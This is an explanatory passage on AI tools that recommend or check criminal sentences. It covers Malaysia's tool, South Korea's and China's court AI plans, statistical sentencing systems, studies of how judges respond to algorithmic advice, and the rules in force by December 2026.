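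The judge enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and in drug cases the quantity. The program recommends a range based on sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. This is a doubtful basis for advising judges in distant Kuala Lumpur if Malaysian regions differ as much as Chinese ones seem to. The company removed race from the inputs, but nationality and occupation may still partly indicate it.

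| Case | Offence | Recommended | Imposed | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, without explanation |
| *Adrian Kheung Peng Yin* (2021) | Causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| *Sukerdi bin Damit* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

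The recommendation was ten months in both drug cases, although the second involved seven times as much methamphetamine. Other facts may explain the identical recommendations, but neither defendant could inspect how they were calculated.

Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reported that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the AI tool's recommendation in a third of cases. All of those cases concerned rape or drug possession. Some judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave higher ones to deter offenders. The institute also criticised the training data, which covered only 2014 to 2019.

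A one-third rate doesn't show how much the tool influenced judges, because those who followed it might have chosen the same term without it, and those who departed from it might still have moved towards it. In *Denis*, the tool recommended ten months and the magistrate added two to send a message, but nobody knows what term the court would have imposed without the recommendation. Measuring the effect would require similar cases in which judges saw no recommendation.

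Lawyers raised most of the objections. The Bar Council said it had received no guidelines and had no chance to gather criminal lawyers' views before courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the tool for 20 types of crime. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, told Reuters that the tool "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates might accept its advice without question.

### South Korea's plans

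In August 2025 an advisory panel to the South Korean judiciary recommended gradually introducing AI to support criminal trials and sentencing. The panel said the courts must first verify that the technology is fair and reliable, and judges must keep the final review, according to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025). The Supreme Court adopted a staged roadmap that December. Choi and Oh report that its tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. They want controlled access to court data in place before any AI system is used.

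So far, South Korea's courts have introduced a research tool that helps judges and staff find and review legal materials. The pilot began in February 2026, according to Financial News' *Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026). The Korea Times reports that the next system will summarise case records, and that later ones should check draft rulings for logical errors. The telecoms company KT and partners including LBox are building a court AI platform over about four years for 14.5 billion won, according to Financial News' *KT, Supreme Court 'AI Platform for Supporting Court Work' Construction* (2025).

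### Statistics instead of recommendations

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, runs a sentencing information system that shows the distribution of prison terms in past cases matching the factors a user selects. It does not recommend a sentence. Such systems can still raise doubts about who is deciding the sentence, and *Judges and Algorithms* (Ho, 2025), a Taiwanese master's thesis, analyses their effect on the legitimacy of punishment.

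Cai Xilei's *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* (2023) lists Canada, Australia, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, Ireland and Israel as having run similar systems, and concludes that all the systems helped make sentencing more consistent. That seems too generous for Canada, where the early attempts ended because judges were indifferent to them.

US federal judges can consult JSIN, a platform that reports five years of sentences for defendants with the same guideline and a similar record. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* tells judges to consider these figures only after calculating the guideline range. Carlton Fields' *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed* objected at the launch that the averages and medians cover only prison sentences. If four of ten similar defendants got probation and six got ten months in prison, the platform would report an average of ten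 months, but the average would be six months if probation counted as zero.

In January 2023 the federal courts announced a two-year study of what happens when presentence reports include this data (U.S. Courts, 2023). The Chinese and Malaysian tools have had no comparable study with real judges and prison terms.

### Lawyers and old sentences

Lawyers want the same comparisons to advise clients and argue cases. In November 2026 the Australian company BarristerAI released a tool that searches for comparable cases and drafts advice on the likely sentence. *BarristerAI launches sentencing research tools for lawyers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the tool links each figure to an extract from the judgment and separates real sentences from statutory benchmarks such as maximum penalties. The company presents the range of sentences as context for a lawyer's judgment, not as a prediction, although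 the drafted advice gives "the sentence to expect".

The *AI-Powered Resentencing* page of Redo.io, an American project, describes a free database of individual prison sentences and models that identify people serving excessive terms for non-serious offences. The project passes these cases to public defenders and district attorneys, who can ask for resentencing. It also works with Stanford's Three Strikes Project, a law clinic for people serving very long sentences for minor crimes.

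Errors do less harm when lawyers use the models to find cases than when courts use them. A wrong flag wastes some of a lawyer's time, and a missed case leaves the prisoner no worse off than before. The larger risk is that lawyers stop looking for people the models never flag.

### What judges do with the advice

The main field studies of judges who receive algorithmic advice concern recidivism-risk scores. The results may not carry over to predicted terms.

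In Virginia, software scores some offenders' risk and recommends alternatives to jail, such as probation, for those at low risk. A study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions found that these recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that jail terms also fell by nearly a month on average and that racial bias persisted.

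Other studies show smaller effects. *Man and machine* cites a trial in which judges followed pretrial recommendations 70% of the time, but in laboratory studies such advice changed people's predictions only modestly. Like Malaysia's one-third, the 70% doesn't show how much the advice changed decisions, because many recommendations match what a judge would do anyway.

A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, which the review cites, found that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice. All but race were associated with more lenient sentences. The conflict is clearest for young offenders, because youth raises the estimated risk of reoffending but, to many judges, makes an offender less blameworthy. A predicted sentence would avoid part of this conflict because it already includes the leniency that earlier judges showed to the young,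 but it would also include those judges' bias.

Judges can improve on the software by overriding it. In a study of 62 judges, some made better pretrial decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out the facts that mattered, such as violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though such an address predicted little.

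Judges may not notice a risk tool's influence on them. Eight judges interviewed for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) used a pretrial risk tool. Their trainers stressed that the judges kept full discretion, but also warned that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. One judge took this warning as a stronger instruction than the trainers had given.

Evidence on how case search tools affect sentence lengths comes from experiments. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023), law students who saw reference cases with harsh sentences gave harsher sentences themselves. Lenient references had no significant effect. If judges reacted the same way, a search tool that returned harsh and lenient cases equally often would still lengthen sentences on average. But the students had no training in sentencing,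 and the lenient references may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

In *Blind or Biased?*, Englich reviews experimental evidence that the prosecutor's demand pulls the judge's sentence towards it, an effect called anchoring, and that even defence lawyers adjust their own proposals to the demand. Software that drafts the prosecutor's recommendation, as in Jiangsu, can therefore affect the sentence even if the judge never uses a prediction tool. A rule about how judges use AI wouldn't cover that software.

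Sentencing guidelines have existed for longer than predictions, so their effect on disparity is easier to study. *Judges on the Benchmark*, by Nguyen and Ridgeway, surveys the earlier research. The average difference in sentence length between two US federal judges fell from 4.9 months to 3.0 after binding guidelines took effect. Voluntary state guidelines brought limited reductions or none, and Alabama, which has had both kinds, saw smaller reductions under the voluntary ones. An advisory prediction is closer to a voluntary guideline, so it may also do little, unless a specific number for the case influences judges more than a general range does.

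### Comparing judges with their peers

Nguyen and Ridgeway propose giving judges feedback on their record instead of advice on each case. They compared each of 424 Pennsylvania judges with a benchmark of other judges' cases that resemble the judge's own on every recorded feature. The method weights those cases to match the judge's mix of cases, then corrects remaining differences with a regression. The estimate is sound if either step is right, provided the records contain the relevant facts.

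The judges most inclined to lock people up imposed some form of custody 22 percentage points more often than their benchmark. For state prison alone, the largest gap was about five points. Judges who jailed fewer people used alternatives such as house arrest and electronic monitoring more often.

Each judge would receive a report on these gaps, with suggestions for decisions to reconsider. Many judges now get feedback mainly near the end of a term, through surveys of lawyers and others. If the top fifth of judges halved their gaps, the share of defendants going to jail or prison across the state would fall by two percentage points. This figure comes from a calculation, not a trial, and assumes that judges would respond to the reports. The reports would also lower the average sentence, as would any check on harsh sentences alone.

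Wu Yuhao's *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (2021) makes a similar proposal for China. It analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective practice, and a small group departed from it for several offences. Wu proposes leaving the majority alone and concentrating on that group. A judge's whole record is also more reliable evidence than a single sentence, because the effects of unrecorded facts partly cancel out over hundreds of cases.

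### The rules in December 2026

China's main guidance on AI in courts is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 5 forbids AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results are for reference only, the person who makes the decision remains responsible for it, and users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Article 6 requires courts to open their AI systems to evaluation and explain the systems' limits in plain terms.

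Under Article 10, courts should also develop warnings for judgments that deviate from the usual standard. A judge can decline to look at a prediction before sentencing but can't stop a platform like Jiangsu's from making one afterwards. The right to refuse protects judges less if their superiors question unexplained deviations.

In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must only assist and that only judges bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Two months later, Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It warns that agents could hollow out a court's core powers.

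The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes a tool as high-risk if it is intended for judicial authorities to use in interpreting facts and law or in applying the law to a case. A program that recommends prison terms fits that description. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep records, and design the program so that people can oversee it and are aware that they may rely on it too readily. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this kind of tool until December 2027 at the latest. Whether they already apply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

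In July 2026, Malaysia had no specific rules on AI in criminal proceedings, though the government was consulting on a general AI bill. It had not formally adopted UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for AI in courts and tribunals, which are advisory. Magistrates could therefore consult a sentence recommended by software, but the Malaysian Bar told lawyers in July 2025 not to use generative AI to predict case outcomes.

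The Kerala High Court in India adopted a policy in July 2025 that bars its district courts from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. In the United States, the *Loomis* ruling limits how Wisconsin courts use risk scores, but no general federal law governs sentencing software.

### A checker after the decision

The timing of a prediction may matter as much as its accuracy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022) suggests showing judges a prediction before their final decision, as a check they control, but names automation bias as a risk. Chen, Cai and colleagues, who built the Deep Gating Network, recommend using the model only in the "Review Phase", as one anonymous checker among the judges who review the presiding judge's decision.

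The presiding judge then chooses a term without being anchored by the program's prediction. Anonymity should also stop the reviewers from giving the prediction extra weight, or dismissing it, because a computer produced it. Models that learn from the facts section of a judgment are poorly suited to forecasting a trial, because that section has not yet been written, but it exists by the review stage.

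But if the judge's wording in the same text hints at the sentence, the program may predict the sentence it is supposed to check and so fail to flag a mistaken term.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Only 40.43% of the Deep Gating Network's predicted total terms were within 20% of the real ones, so flagging every larger gap would have flagged about 14,200 of the 23,797 test cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 sentences are mistaken, and the program flags 90% of those but also 60% of the sound ones. It then raises 615 flags, of which 45 are right, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore it. A wider margin would produce fewer flags but miss more mistakes.

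*Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* used an LSTM to test this kind of detection on 460,486 Chinese judgments. It found the most deviations in three offences, including misappropriating company funds. Legal experts examined two flagged cases, which is too few to show how often the flags are correct.

An independent checker should also not see the judge's sentence first. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) repeated the dice experiment on a model called Jev, which had answered each of nine trick questions correctly 500 times. Jev's sentences still changed with the irrelevant dice total, mostly rising as the total rose. A model like Jev might well be biased towards the judge's 36 months if asked whether that term is reasonable. Human reviewers are open to the same bias, so they would do better to write down their own term before seeing the judge's or the model's.
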